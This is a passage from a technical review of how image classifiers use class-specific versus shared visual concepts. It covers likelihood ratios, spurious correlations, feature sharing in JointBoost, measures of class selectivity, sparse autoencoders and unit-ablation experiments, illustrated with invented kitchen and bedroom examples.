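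Rosch and Mervis used the idea to study why people find some members of a category more typical than others. Students rated how typical 15 pictures of chairs and 15 of cars were. Other students listed the attributes of each picture, and of pictures from neighbouring categories such as sofas and trucks. The more attributes a picture shared with the neighbouring categories, the less typical students rated it, with rank correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

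They also ran an experiment that controlled the overlap. Students learned to sort strings of five letters or digits into two categories. All the strings in one category resembled each other equally, but they shared between zero and five characters with the other category. Students made an average of 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap, 9.4 on the middle ones and 12.6 on those with the most. Even after learning the categories, they took 1,125 milliseconds to classify the strings with the most overlap, compared with 909 for those with the least.

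This is good evidence that overlap makes classification harder for people, but it doesn't show why. Every string had five characters, so each additional shared character meant one fewer distinctive character. The students may have made more errors because the shared characters misled them, or only because they had fewer distinctive characters to use.

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argue that cue validity is highest for categories at a middle level, such as *chair*. Members of a broader category, such as *furniture*, have few attributes in common, while members of a narrower one, such as *kitchen chair*, share most of their attributes with living-room chairs. By this reasoning, a network that must distinguish dog breeds has few class-specific concepts to use.

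### From ratios to logits

If the objects in a room occur independently within each class, their log ratios add up, including those for missing objects. A fifth of kitchens have no visible stove, compared with 98% of dining rooms, so the absence of a stove favours a dining room by 4.9 to 1.

Let $x$ be 1 if an object is visible and 0 if not, and let $p$ and $q$ be its frequencies in kitchens and dining rooms. Its log ratio is then

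$$x \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-x) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q} = x \log \frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)} + \log \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is a fixed weight times $x$, plus a constant. For the stove the weight is 5.28 and the constant −1.59, and they add up to the 3.69 in the table when the stove is visible.

A linear final layer does arithmetic of the same form. Because softmax depends only on differences between logits, the log odds of two classes are

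$$\log \frac{P_K}{P_D} = S_K - S_D = \sum_k (w_k^K - w_k^D)\, F_k,$$

plus a constant if the layer has one. Each unit's total response $F_k$ takes the place of $x$, and the difference between its two class weights takes the place of the fixed weight. The wall corresponds to a unit with equal weights for both classes.

Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, works out this reading for networks with a softmax output. He treats each feature as a piece of evidence for or against a class, and points out that a probability of 50% can mean either that there is no evidence either way or that there is strong evidence on both sides. In the kitchen example, a bare wall gives 50%, if we ignore the absence of other objects. A stove and six independent objects like the plate give 54% for kitchen, since $1.8^6$ is 34. A seventh such object would lower that to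 40% and change the answer, although it is weak evidence by itself.

The weights in a network's final layer only partly resemble log-likelihood ratios. A unit's response varies in strength, so a large table may count for more than a small one, and a "table unit" can respond to things that aren't tables. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the total error and doesn't estimate a ratio for any concept. Denœux adds that the constants can be divided among the features in many ways without changing the output, so the output alone doesn't determine how much evidence each feature supplied. The convolutional units of AlexNet and VGG-16 don't feed the logits directly, so they have no final-layer weights to compare with the ratios. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore a standard for how a network should use a concept, and only roughly describes what the network does.

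### When three objects are worth one

Adding up log ratios is correct only if the objects are independent within each class. The general rule, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues set it out, is to count each new clue only for what it adds to the earlier ones. For two clues this means

$$\log \frac{P(e_1, e_2 \mid K)}{P(e_1, e_2 \mid D)} = \log \frac{P(e_1 \mid K)}{P(e_1 \mid D)} + \log \frac{P(e_2 \mid e_1, K)}{P(e_2 \mid e_1, D)}.$$

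Suppose we see a table, a chair and a plate in a photograph, and ignore the stove. If the three objects are independent, their ratios multiply to 5.8, which makes a dining room 85% likely. If they always occur together, the chair and the plate are certain in either room once we have seen the table, so their ratios are 1. The three objects then give no more evidence than the table alone, and the probability of a dining room is 64%. In real rooms, the dependence between objects is somewhere between these two extremes.

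If the picture also contains a stove, the probability of a kitchen is 96% when the objects in the table setting always occur together. Treating those objects as independent counts the table setting three times and lowers the probability to 87%, which still gives the right answer. The same error can change the answer when the class-specific clue is weaker. Suppose a microwave is visible in 40% of kitchens and 10% of dining rooms, a ratio of 4. The microwave and table setting together make a kitchen 69% likely, but a classifier that counts the table setting as three separate clues gives a dining room a probability of 59%.

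A trained final layer can avoid this mistake. If tables, chairs and plates always occur together in the training photographs, training can give their three units the combined weight of one. But the photographs don't determine how that weight is divided among the units. If the plate unit gets all of it, a plate on a kitchen counter will count as much as a complete table setting.

The rule for two clues also implies that a concept equally common in both classes can carry information when combined with another. Suppose half of all kitchens and half of all dining rooms have a window, but every kitchen window is above a visible sink and no dining room has a sink. A window alone favours neither room, but a window without a visible sink must belong to a dining room.

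### Five routes to an error

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' rule to separate several causes of error. They describe an image by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and its other attributes $a$, and write the probability of class $y$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

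The middle factor is 1 for any attribute that is independent of the class, so only attributes with uneven frequencies affect the answer. (Strictly, the attribute has to be independent of the class among images with the same core features, as the window and the sink show.)

Uneven sharing is the most direct solution to the puzzle. If a classifier could recognise only the table setting, its best rule would be to answer *dining room* when it detected one and *kitchen* otherwise. It would be right about 90% of dining rooms and 50% of kitchens, an average of 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognising the table setting would cause every mistake on kitchens but still raise overall accuracy. An error caused by a shared concept therefore doesn't prove that the network would do better without that concept. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) describes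 the same mechanism for spurious attributes, which become predictive when they occur much more often with one label than with the others.

A photograph can also be misclassified because a class-specific concept is missing. If stoves and table settings occur independently in kitchens, 10% of kitchens show a table setting and no stove. An ideal classifier that uses only these objects gives such photographs a 90% probability of being dining rooms, so it gets all of these kitchens wrong. If it answered *kitchen* instead, it would get them right but misclassify 88% of dining rooms. Such errors are unavoidable unless the photograph contains another clue, such as tiles or a tap. But if the stove is in plain view and the network fails to detect it, the error is due to the network.

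Correlated evidence is a third way a classifier can be misled. This is always a fault in the classifier, because the training data contain the information needed to count the evidence correctly.

Unequal class sizes, the fourth route, act through the last factor, $P(y)$. If the training set has nine dining rooms for every kitchen, the odds are 9 to 1 against a kitchen before any clue is considered. A microwave alone then gives a kitchen a probability of only 31%, although microwaves are four times as likely to appear in a kitchen as in a dining room. This probability is correct for new photographs with the same proportions. If half the new photographs are kitchens, the network will predict *dining room* too often, and a weak shared clue will more often be enough to produce that prediction.

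Mehta (2025) argues in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* that uneven co-occurrence and unequal group sizes can be equally harmful. Under the paper's formula, a spurious correlation of strength $\alpha$ lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group about as much as an imbalance of $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ to 1 between groups, so a correlation of 0.8 would match an imbalance of 9 to 1. The formula relies on assumptions about how the features overlap, so I would treat it as a rule of thumb.

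The fifth route is a change in co-occurrence after training. Suppose the network learned from photographs of houses with separate dining rooms, and the new photographs come from small flats where 90% of the kitchens contain a table. The table's ratio is now 1, but the network still uses the old value of 1.8, so answers that were right for the old photographs are systematically wrong for the new ones.

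Some combinations may also be rare or absent in training, because the number of combinations doubles with each added attribute. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) notes that $N$ attributes that are each present or absent define $2^N$ subgroups, so ten attributes define 1,024. Even a few groups can be very unequal in size. The Waterbirds dataset, which Yang and colleagues include in their tests, has only two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, but its largest group has 3,498 of the 4,795 training images and its smallest has 56.

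A network can also rely on a spurious feature even when a core feature is available. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) shows this with an artificial task that has one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. The spurious feature is much faster to learn because of its scale. A linear model trained in the ordinary way used it to separate most of the examples and memorised the exceptions using the noise features. When majority examples were removed from the training set so that the spurious feature was no longer correlated with the class, the model relied on the core feature instead.

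Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that existing methods improve accuracy on the worst-affected groups for some of these shifts but not for others. Correcting for class sizes, for example, does not change a table's uneven frequencies.

### Why classifiers share features

Despite these risks, relying on class-specific features alone also has drawbacks, as Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2007) show in *Sharing Visual Features for Multiclass and Multiview Object Detection*. They built detectors for 21 kinds of object, including mugs, chairs and traffic lights, in cluttered photographs. The features were small fragments of the training images, 4 to 14 pixels wide, rather than concepts that a person could easily name.

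The method, JointBoost, builds the detectors from simple rules. Each rule checks whether one feature exceeds a threshold and adds a number to the log odds that an object is present. At every step, the algorithm chooses the feature and the set of classes sharing it that together most reduce the total error. Trying every subset of the 21 classes would mean testing over two million subsets per step, so the algorithm starts with the best single class and adds others one at a time.

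On an artificial problem with nine classes, sharing reduced the number of rules needed for the same performance from 63 to 17. On photographs, with up to 29 classes, the number of features grew in proportion to the number of classes when each detector had its own features. With sharing, it grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of classes, so doubling the classes added a roughly fixed number of features. *ShareBoost* (2011), a later method, reduced errors faster than JointBoost when it could use only a few features.

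Sharing features also reduces the training data needed, because every class that uses a feature supplies examples for it. Separate detectors needed about 2.1 times as many training examples as shared ones to perform equally well on 12 kinds of object, and 4.8 times as many on 12 views of a car, which have more in common.

Class-specific features still have an advantage when a detector has to find only one object. A shared feature is less informative about any single class, so each detector needs more of them. When Torralba and colleagues trained a detector for one traffic sign alone, it mostly used pieces of the sign, but when they trained it together with 20 others, it used generic arrangements of edges. Sharing mainly reduces the total number of features and training examples needed, and with enough of both, the two kinds of detector perform equally well.

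Another of their experiments combined finding faces with recognising expressions. All the expression classes shared the first five features, which helped distinguish faces from the background but not smiles from frowns.

Torralba and colleagues remark that the more features two objects share, the more likely the detectors are to confuse them. This resembles the 2017 claim about shared concepts, but the confusion can arise without shared features pushing the network towards the wrong class. A mug and a cup are easy to confuse because they differ in few features, and removing the features they share would make both harder to tell from the background. A scene full of walls and floors could be hard to classify for the same reason, even if the network never counts a floor as evidence for the wrong room.

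## Measuring class specificity in data and in networks

To test whether class-specific concepts help a network more than shared ones, researchers need to measure how specific a concept is. The 2017 study's uniqueness score depends only on how many classes contain the concept. Other measures account for how often the concept occurs in each class, or use the responses of the network's units instead of annotations. These different measures can rank the same concepts in opposite orders.

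An invented example makes the measures easier to compare. Suppose a network has to distinguish four equally common classes: bedroom, kitchen, street and beach.

- A bed is visible in 90% of bedrooms and in 2% of the photographs of each other class.
- A cradle is visible in 4% of bedrooms and nowhere else.
- A ceiling is visible in every bedroom and every kitchen, but in no street or beach.

Suppose also that the network has one unit for each concept, which outputs 1 if the concept is in the photograph and 0 otherwise. Real units never respond this cleanly, but this assumption lets us apply measures of data and measures of networks to the same three concepts.

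### Measures from annotated images

The uniqueness score is 0 for the bed, 0.75 for the cradle and 0.5 for the ceiling. The bed gets the lowest possible score because every class contains a few beds.

Search engines have long used a similar measure, inverse document frequency (IDF), which gives a word more weight if few documents contain it. With classes in place of documents, it is

$$\text{IDF} = \log_2 \frac{N}{n},$$

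where $N$ is the number of classes and $n$ the number that contain the concept. It ranges from 0 to $\log_2 N$, and the three concepts score 0, 2 and 1. Since uniqueness is $1 - n/N$, IDF is just uniqueness on another scale and always ranks concepts in the same order.

Search engines usually multiply IDF by how often the word occurs in the document. The equivalent here is to multiply by within-class frequency, which for bedrooms gives 0 for the bed, 0.08 for the cradle and 1 for the ceiling. This lowers the cradle's score, but the bed still scores 0 because its IDF is 0, even though its within-class frequency is 90%. Computing IDF from photographs instead of classes doesn't solve the problem either. The cradle occurs in 1% of all photographs, so its IDF would be 6.6, but a lens scratch that appears in 1% of the photographs of every class would have the same IDF while giving no information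 about the class.

Mutual information avoids these problems by using the actual frequencies. It measures how much knowing whether a concept is present reduces uncertainty about the class, on average over all photographs:

$$I(C;X) = \sum_{c}\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}} P(c,x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c,x)}{P(c)\,P(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, so the result lies between 0 and 1 bit.

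With four equally likely classes, the uncertainty about a photograph's class is 2 bits. Knowing whether there is a ceiling always leaves two equally likely classes, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between ceiling and class is 1 bit. Seeing a bed reduces the uncertainty to 0.44 bits, but only 24% of the photographs contain one. In the other 76% the uncertainty is 1.74 bits, because the missing bed nearly rules out a bedroom but leaves the other three classes open. The average is 1.43 bits, so the bed's mutual information is 0.57 bits. Seeing a cradle removes all uncertainty, but 99% of the photographs have no cradle, and their class remains almost as uncertain as before. The cradle's mutual information is therefore only 0.02 bits.

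Mutual information doesn't show which class a concept is most associated with. Because it averages over all classes, it is also low for a concept that matters for only one of them. With 365 equally common classes, an object that appears in every photograph of one class and in no other photographs carries just 0.027 bits, while a concept that separates half of the classes from the other half carries about 1 bit. When there are many classes, mutual information therefore tends to be higher for shared concepts than for class-specific ones, provided that the shared concepts are spread unevenly across classes.

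### Measures from a network

The best-known network measure is the class selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, take it from earlier work by Morcos and others, who had borrowed the idea from neuroscience. They average a unit's feature map over all positions to get one number per image, and then average these numbers over the images of each class. The index compares the highest class average, $\mu_{\max}$, with the average response to all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

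$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

They add a tiny constant to the denominator in case a unit never responds. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average response to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. The bed unit scores 0.88 / 0.92, or 0.96, and the cradle unit scores 1. For the ceiling, the average over the other three classes is one third, because one of them also has ceilings, so the index is 0.5.

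Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low score, as the ceiling unit does. The index also doesn't account for rarity, so a cradle unit would still score 1 if cradles appeared in only one bedroom in a million. Because the index uses averages, it can give the same score to a unit that responds strongly to a few bedrooms and one that responds weakly to all of them.

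Selectivity scores from networks with different numbers of classes aren't comparable. If a unit responds equally to $m$ of $N$ classes and to no others, its selectivity index is $(N-m)/(N+m-2)$. A unit that responds to two classes scores 0.5 when there are four classes, but 0.998 with ImageNet's 1,000. A unit that responds equally to all 118 of ImageNet's dog breeds still scores 0.79. A unit for a widely shared concept can therefore have a high selectivity score on ImageNet.

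Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, use the selectivity index alongside two other measures, on AlexNet and ResNet18. Class correlation is the ordinary correlation, over many images, between a unit's response $a_k$ and the probability $P_c$ that the network gives to class $c$:

$$\text{corr}(k,c) = \frac{E[(a_k - \bar a_k)(P_c - \bar P_c)]}{\sigma_{a_k}\,\sigma_{P_c}}.$$

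Class correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and Zhou and colleagues take the highest value over all classes. If our network were always certain and right, this value would be 0.89 for the bed unit, 0.17 for the cradle unit and 0.58 for the ceiling unit. The cradle unit scores low because it doesn't respond to most bedrooms. Sharing a concept among classes also lowers the correlation much more than it lowers selectivity. Under the same assumptions, the unit for all 118 dog breeds would have a class correlation of only 0.09 on ImageNet.

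Neither measure shows that a unit affects the network's answer. The other measure used by Zhou and colleagues, the largest accuracy drop for any class, does test this. They ablate the unit, measure each class's accuracy again and take the largest fall:

$$D_k = \max_c \left( A_c - A_c^{\text{without } k} \right).$$

The drop in a class's accuracy after a unit is ablated can't exceed the class's original accuracy, and for some classes it may be negative, which means ablation helped. Looking at classes separately matters because a fall of 20 percentage points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points.

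The drop depends on what else the network has learned. If two units detect beds, ablating either one may have almost no effect, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, even if the network relies heavily on beds. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unimportant.

In networks where a linear layer follows the feature maps directly, such as ResNet but not AlexNet or VGG-16, there is a cheaper alternative. It multiplies a unit's average total response to a class by its weight for that class:

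$$M_k^c = \bar F_k^c \, w_k^c.$$

This is the unit's average contribution to the class's logit. It can be any positive or negative number, and its scale varies from network to network.

A unit can contribute positively to a class without favouring it over other classes, as the floor unit did in the first bedroom example. Subtracting the unit's average contribution over all classes corrects for this. In that example, the floor unit's contribution to *bedroom* falls from 0.6 to −0.2, and the bed unit's falls from 4.0 to 2.3.

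A unit's importance to a class also does not show whether the concept it detects belongs to that class. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) ranked the units of a ResNet-50 by an importance score for each ImageNet class and kept the top five. One unit that seems to detect mountains was in the top five for *volcano* and *valley*, where mountains are a core feature, and also for *marmot* and *ski*, where they are spurious.

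Another measure needs no class labels. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) applies it to a convolutional network that removes noise from images. For a channel with responses $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to $n$ images, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |a_i|\right)^2}{n \sum_i a_i^2}.$$

For an on-off unit, this ratio is the share of images that activate it: 0.24 for the bed, 0.01 for the cradle and 0.5 for the ceiling. The paper uses the ratio to separate specialised channels from common ones, which seem to capture features such as brightness or the overall structure of a scene. But the ratio measures rarity, as does an IDF that counts photographs, so a channel for lens scratches would look as specialised as one for cradles.

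### The most specific concept can be nearly useless

The last two rows of this table apply to a hypothetical classifier that uses the concept as well as possible and has no other information about the photograph.

| Measure | Bed | Cradle | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| IDF over classes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.57 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Class selectivity | 0.96 | 1 | 0.5 |
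| Highest class correlation | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Largest class accuracy drop (points) | 90 | 4 | 100 |
| Overall accuracy using this concept alone | 47% | 26% | 50% |

The cradle has the highest uniqueness and selectivity, but a classifier that could detect only cradles would do just one percentage point better than guessing. The ceiling is the most informative of the three, even though it is the least selective.

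The most informative concept also depends on the question. If the network only had to decide whether a photograph shows a bedroom, the bed would still provide 0.57 bits of information, but the ceiling would provide only 0.31, because it can't separate bedrooms from kitchens.

The 2017 study's popularity threshold would rightly exclude the cradle, which appears in far fewer than 21 of 50 bedrooms. The bed would pass that threshold, but its uniqueness of 0 would put it among the "misleading" concepts, although it is an excellent clue to a bedroom. Real annotations may well contain similar cases. Mutual information, or the full set of within-class frequencies, would be a better basis for dividing concepts into the two groups.

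### Sparse autoencoders

The network measures so far describe whole units, but many units respond to several unrelated concepts. A unit that responds to beds and boats would look only moderately selective, even if both concepts were highly class-specific. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to compress and rebuild the activity of one layer of a larger network. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe the basic version. It takes the layer's values as a list of numbers $x$ and turns them into a much longer list of features $z$, from which it then tries to rebuild the original:

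$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each image with a few features. Another version drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest feature values for each image. Ideally, beds and boats then get separate features, even if they shared a unit in the original network.

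Much of this work uses vision transformers, which have no sliding filters, but two studies use ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an autoencoder on the values just before its final layer, after fine-tuning the network on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. To find the features that characterise a class, he averaged each one over the images of that class and ranked them by the size of the average. (His features can be negative, so one with an inconsistent sign averages out to almost nothing.)

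Most classes had a single dominant feature. Weaker features were often shared, including one for towers, which responded to churches and to petrol pumps with a tower-like shape. Suppressing it hurt accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, so two classes can share a feature without relying on it equally. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the dominant features were shared more often. Flovik's ranking shows how strong a feature is within a class, so a feature equally strong in every class would rank high in all of them. Judging whether a feature is specific to a class therefore requires comparing its averages across classes.

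*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 16 can be active at once, and a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. It measures each feature's "semantic consistency", which is the share of its most strongly activating images that belong to the most common class among them. If we counted all images that activate a unit in our example, the bed would score 0.94, the cradle 1 and the ceiling 0.5, so the measure has the same weaknesses as the selectivity index. It also ignores weaker responses, so a feature that responded strongly to church towers and weakly to petrol pumps could get a perfect score.

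These measures treat a feature for all whales much like one for whales and teapots. Olson and colleagues distinguish the two with the hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels, in which *Pembroke corgi* is a kind of *corgi* and *corgi* a kind of *dog*. They record the set $C_k$ of classes that activate feature $k$, and find the smallest category $h_k$ in the hierarchy that contains all of them. They then calculate two numbers:

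$$\text{height} = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{c \in C_k} \text{dist}(c, h_k), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|},$$

where $L(h_k)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. Height is the average number of steps from the classes up to the category, so it shows how general the category is. Coverage is the share of the category's classes that activate the feature. A feature that responds to every kind of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1.

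They applied this to all 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer. Of 491,520 autoencoder features, only 479, about one in a thousand, had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original units. A feature that responds to a single class automatically gets a coverage of 1, so features that respond to several classes are more interesting. Layer 36 had 90 of these with full coverage, for groups such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

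*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same network, mentions a layer-24 feature that responded to seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119. A single unrelated class can also sharply lower the score. Suppose a feature responds to all 118 dog breeds and to one kind of car. If the smallest category that includes both dogs and cars has 900 classes, the coverage falls from 1 to 0.13. The hierarchy also groups classes by object, and classes that share snow or grass may have nothing else in common, so coverage can't identify a feature for either background as a coherent concept. The measure is therefore better suited to families of similar classes than to shared backgrounds. Olson and colleagues also tested a ResNet, but only for accuracy and reconstruction, so the hierarchy results may not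 hold for convolutional networks.

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) builds class specificity into the training of an autoencoder. The autoencoder learns a table of affinities between 0 and 1, with a row for each of its 16,384 features and a column for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Training rewards it for representing an image with features that have a high affinity with the image's class. The total affinity is fixed at an average of 40 classes per feature, but its distribution is learned, so a feature may specialise in one class or be shared by many.

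The method also has a link to the frequencies in annotated images. For a simplified version, Stępień and colleagues prove that the best table depends on pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(i,c) = \log \frac{P(\text{feature } i \text{ active} \mid c)}{P(\text{feature } i \text{ active})}.$$

On its own, PMI has the same problem as IDF. In logarithms to base 2, it is 1.9 for beds and bedrooms, 1 for ceilings and bedrooms, and 2 for cradles and bedrooms, so the cradle again scores highest. But the proof sets a higher threshold for rare features, which exactly cancels this effect and leaves only a threshold on how often the feature is active within the class. With a threshold of 50%, the bed would belong to bedrooms, the ceiling to bedrooms and kitchens, and the cradle to no class. The authors expected rare features to lose their classes in this way, but they didn't see it happen in their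 experiments and aren't sure why. Those experiments use a training loss that the proof doesn't cover.

To check the table, they compared it with affinities calculated from the validation images. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the three versions of their method scored between 0.82 and 0.85, while ordinary autoencoders, with affinities calculated after training, scored between 0.09 and 0.56. With shuffled class labels, the similarity fell to 0.02. The method had an advantage because the ordinary autoencoders never saw the labels during training. They also chose the average of 40 classes per feature, so the table can't show how much sharing there is in the original network, CLIP ViT-L/14, which is another transformer.

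The specificity of a feature depends on the autoencoder as well as on the network. Stępień and colleagues cite earlier findings that autoencoders trained with different random starting values learn substantially different features, and that one concept can be split across several features. For the same network, one autoencoder might have a single feature for wheels, which is shared between classes, while another has separate class-specific features for car wheels and bicycle wheels.

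Autoencoder features also need not matter for classification, because the autoencoder learns only to rebuild the layer's values. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP's vision transformers in *Beyond Interpretability*. Strengthening all of an image's active features raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to 4.1 percentage points. Using the true labels of similar images to choose which features to strengthen raised it by up to 21.4 points. They conclude that the features most useful for reconstruction may not be the most useful for classification. But using the same labels without an autoencoder raised accuracy by 20.2 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from the labels.

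A more direct test is to remove features. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trains a new linear classifier on the autoencoder's features, sets those with the largest weights for a class to zero and measures how far accuracy on that class falls. A drop shows that the features contain information about the class, but not that the original network's classifier uses it.

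### Which photographs, and how many

Any measure based on annotations depends on the annotated images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used Network Dissection to label 123 units of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, another image set with outlines of objects and their parts. The labels differed greatly between the two sets for 60 of the units. One unit, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal.

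Such a unit might respond to both pool tables and horses. But Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the label from one set usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other. They suspect this is because the sets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's.

The choice of images also affects which concepts seem to matter for a class. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the network's answers from the annotated concepts. Dogs were among the most important concepts for *corn field* with Pascal images but not with ADE20K images. They recommend using images that resemble the network's training data, which suggests using ADE20K for a scene network. They tested only one scene network, so the share of changed labels may not apply to others.

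They also found that many concepts are harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a scale adjusted for how common each item is, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. *Bathroom* scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for toilets, 18.8% for showers and 11.1% for bathtubs. A network that rarely detects bathtubs can't make much use of them as a clue, even if the annotations show that they are an excellent one.

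Small samples can also make a concept look class-specific by chance. If an object appeared in 1% of the photographs of each of the 16 classes in the 2017 study, a sample of 50 photographs per class would include it in only about six classes. Its uniqueness would then be about 0.6 instead of 0.

The selectivity index has the same problem. Suppose an on-off unit responds to a random 1% of images, regardless of class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so the class with the most images that activate the unit will probably have four. That is 8% of the class, compared with an average of 1%, which gives the unit a selectivity of 0.78 even though it carries no information about class. With 1,300 images per class, the index would still be about 0.3.

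Small samples also inflate estimates of mutual information. For a concept that is present or absent, the average excess is roughly $(N-1)/(2n \ln 2)$ bits, where $N$ is the number of classes and $n$ is the total number of images. With 365 classes and 50 images of each, the excess is 0.014 bits, about half the mutual information of a perfect indicator of a single class.

Taking the largest of many accuracy drops exaggerates in the same way. Suppose ablating a unit randomly turns 2% of the network's answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, so it harms no class on average. The largest drop for any class on ImageNet's validation set would still be around 10 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues had 200 images per class for Places and 50 for ImageNet, so their measurements for single classes are more reliable on Places.

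A simple safeguard is to use half of the images to find a unit's preferred class and the other half to measure its selectivity or accuracy drop for that class. If the unit has no real preference, the result should be close to zero.

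## Experiments that change the network: removing units and training for or against selectivity

Setting a single unit of a network to zero usually has almost no effect on overall accuracy, but it can make the network much worse at recognising a few classes. Researchers disagreed for several years about whether this makes class-selective units important. Their experiments change the network itself, so they can identify causes, while the 2017 study could identify only a correlation. However, these experiments test units, and a class-selective unit is not the same as a detector for a class-specific concept.

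### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* whether networks depend more on class-selective units than on others. They studied a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They ablated one unit at a time and measured how much the loss on test images changed. The loss, which training minimises, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

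In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced the selectivity index with mutual information.

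Combining a network's layers can by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance. In all three networks, ablations did more damage in early layers than in later ones, and in the two convolutional networks the later units were more selective. Morcos and colleagues therefore had to examine each layer separately, and they found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In later layers, where object detectors emerge, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

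Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values during training. With it, individual units were less class-selective but had more mutual information with the class, and the network was more robust to losing many units at once. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features, so their results may not apply to units that detect things like beds.

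### Accuracy class by class

Zhou and colleagues replied later in 2018 that overall accuracy reflects little of what a selective unit does. One unit in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms.

With 365 equally common classes, a 0.2-point fall in overall accuracy means that individual classes lost a total of about 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those, or about half (the overall figures are rounded, so this is approximate). The other 363 classes lost about 0.1 points each on average.

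Other units gave similar results. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the *waterfall* class by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, wheels are an important part of all three classes that lost the most accuracy when a wheel unit was removed.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the scene network, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, but probably not by enough to explain drops this large. With 200 test images per class, if 2% of answers changed at random from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, the largest drop would be only around 4 points.

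Zhou and colleagues also correlated each unit's selectivity with the change in accuracy after removing it, counting a fall in accuracy as a negative change. The correlation was positive for overall accuracy, so removing a more selective unit reduced it less, as Morcos and colleagues had found. The correlation was negative for accuracy on the worst-affected class, so removing a more selective unit reduced that class's accuracy more. Both groups' findings were therefore correct, because they concerned different measures of accuracy.

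A unit's IoU with its best-matching concept also predicted how much removing the unit harmed the worst-affected class, but less strongly than selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units that match nameable concepts spread their contribution over many classes.

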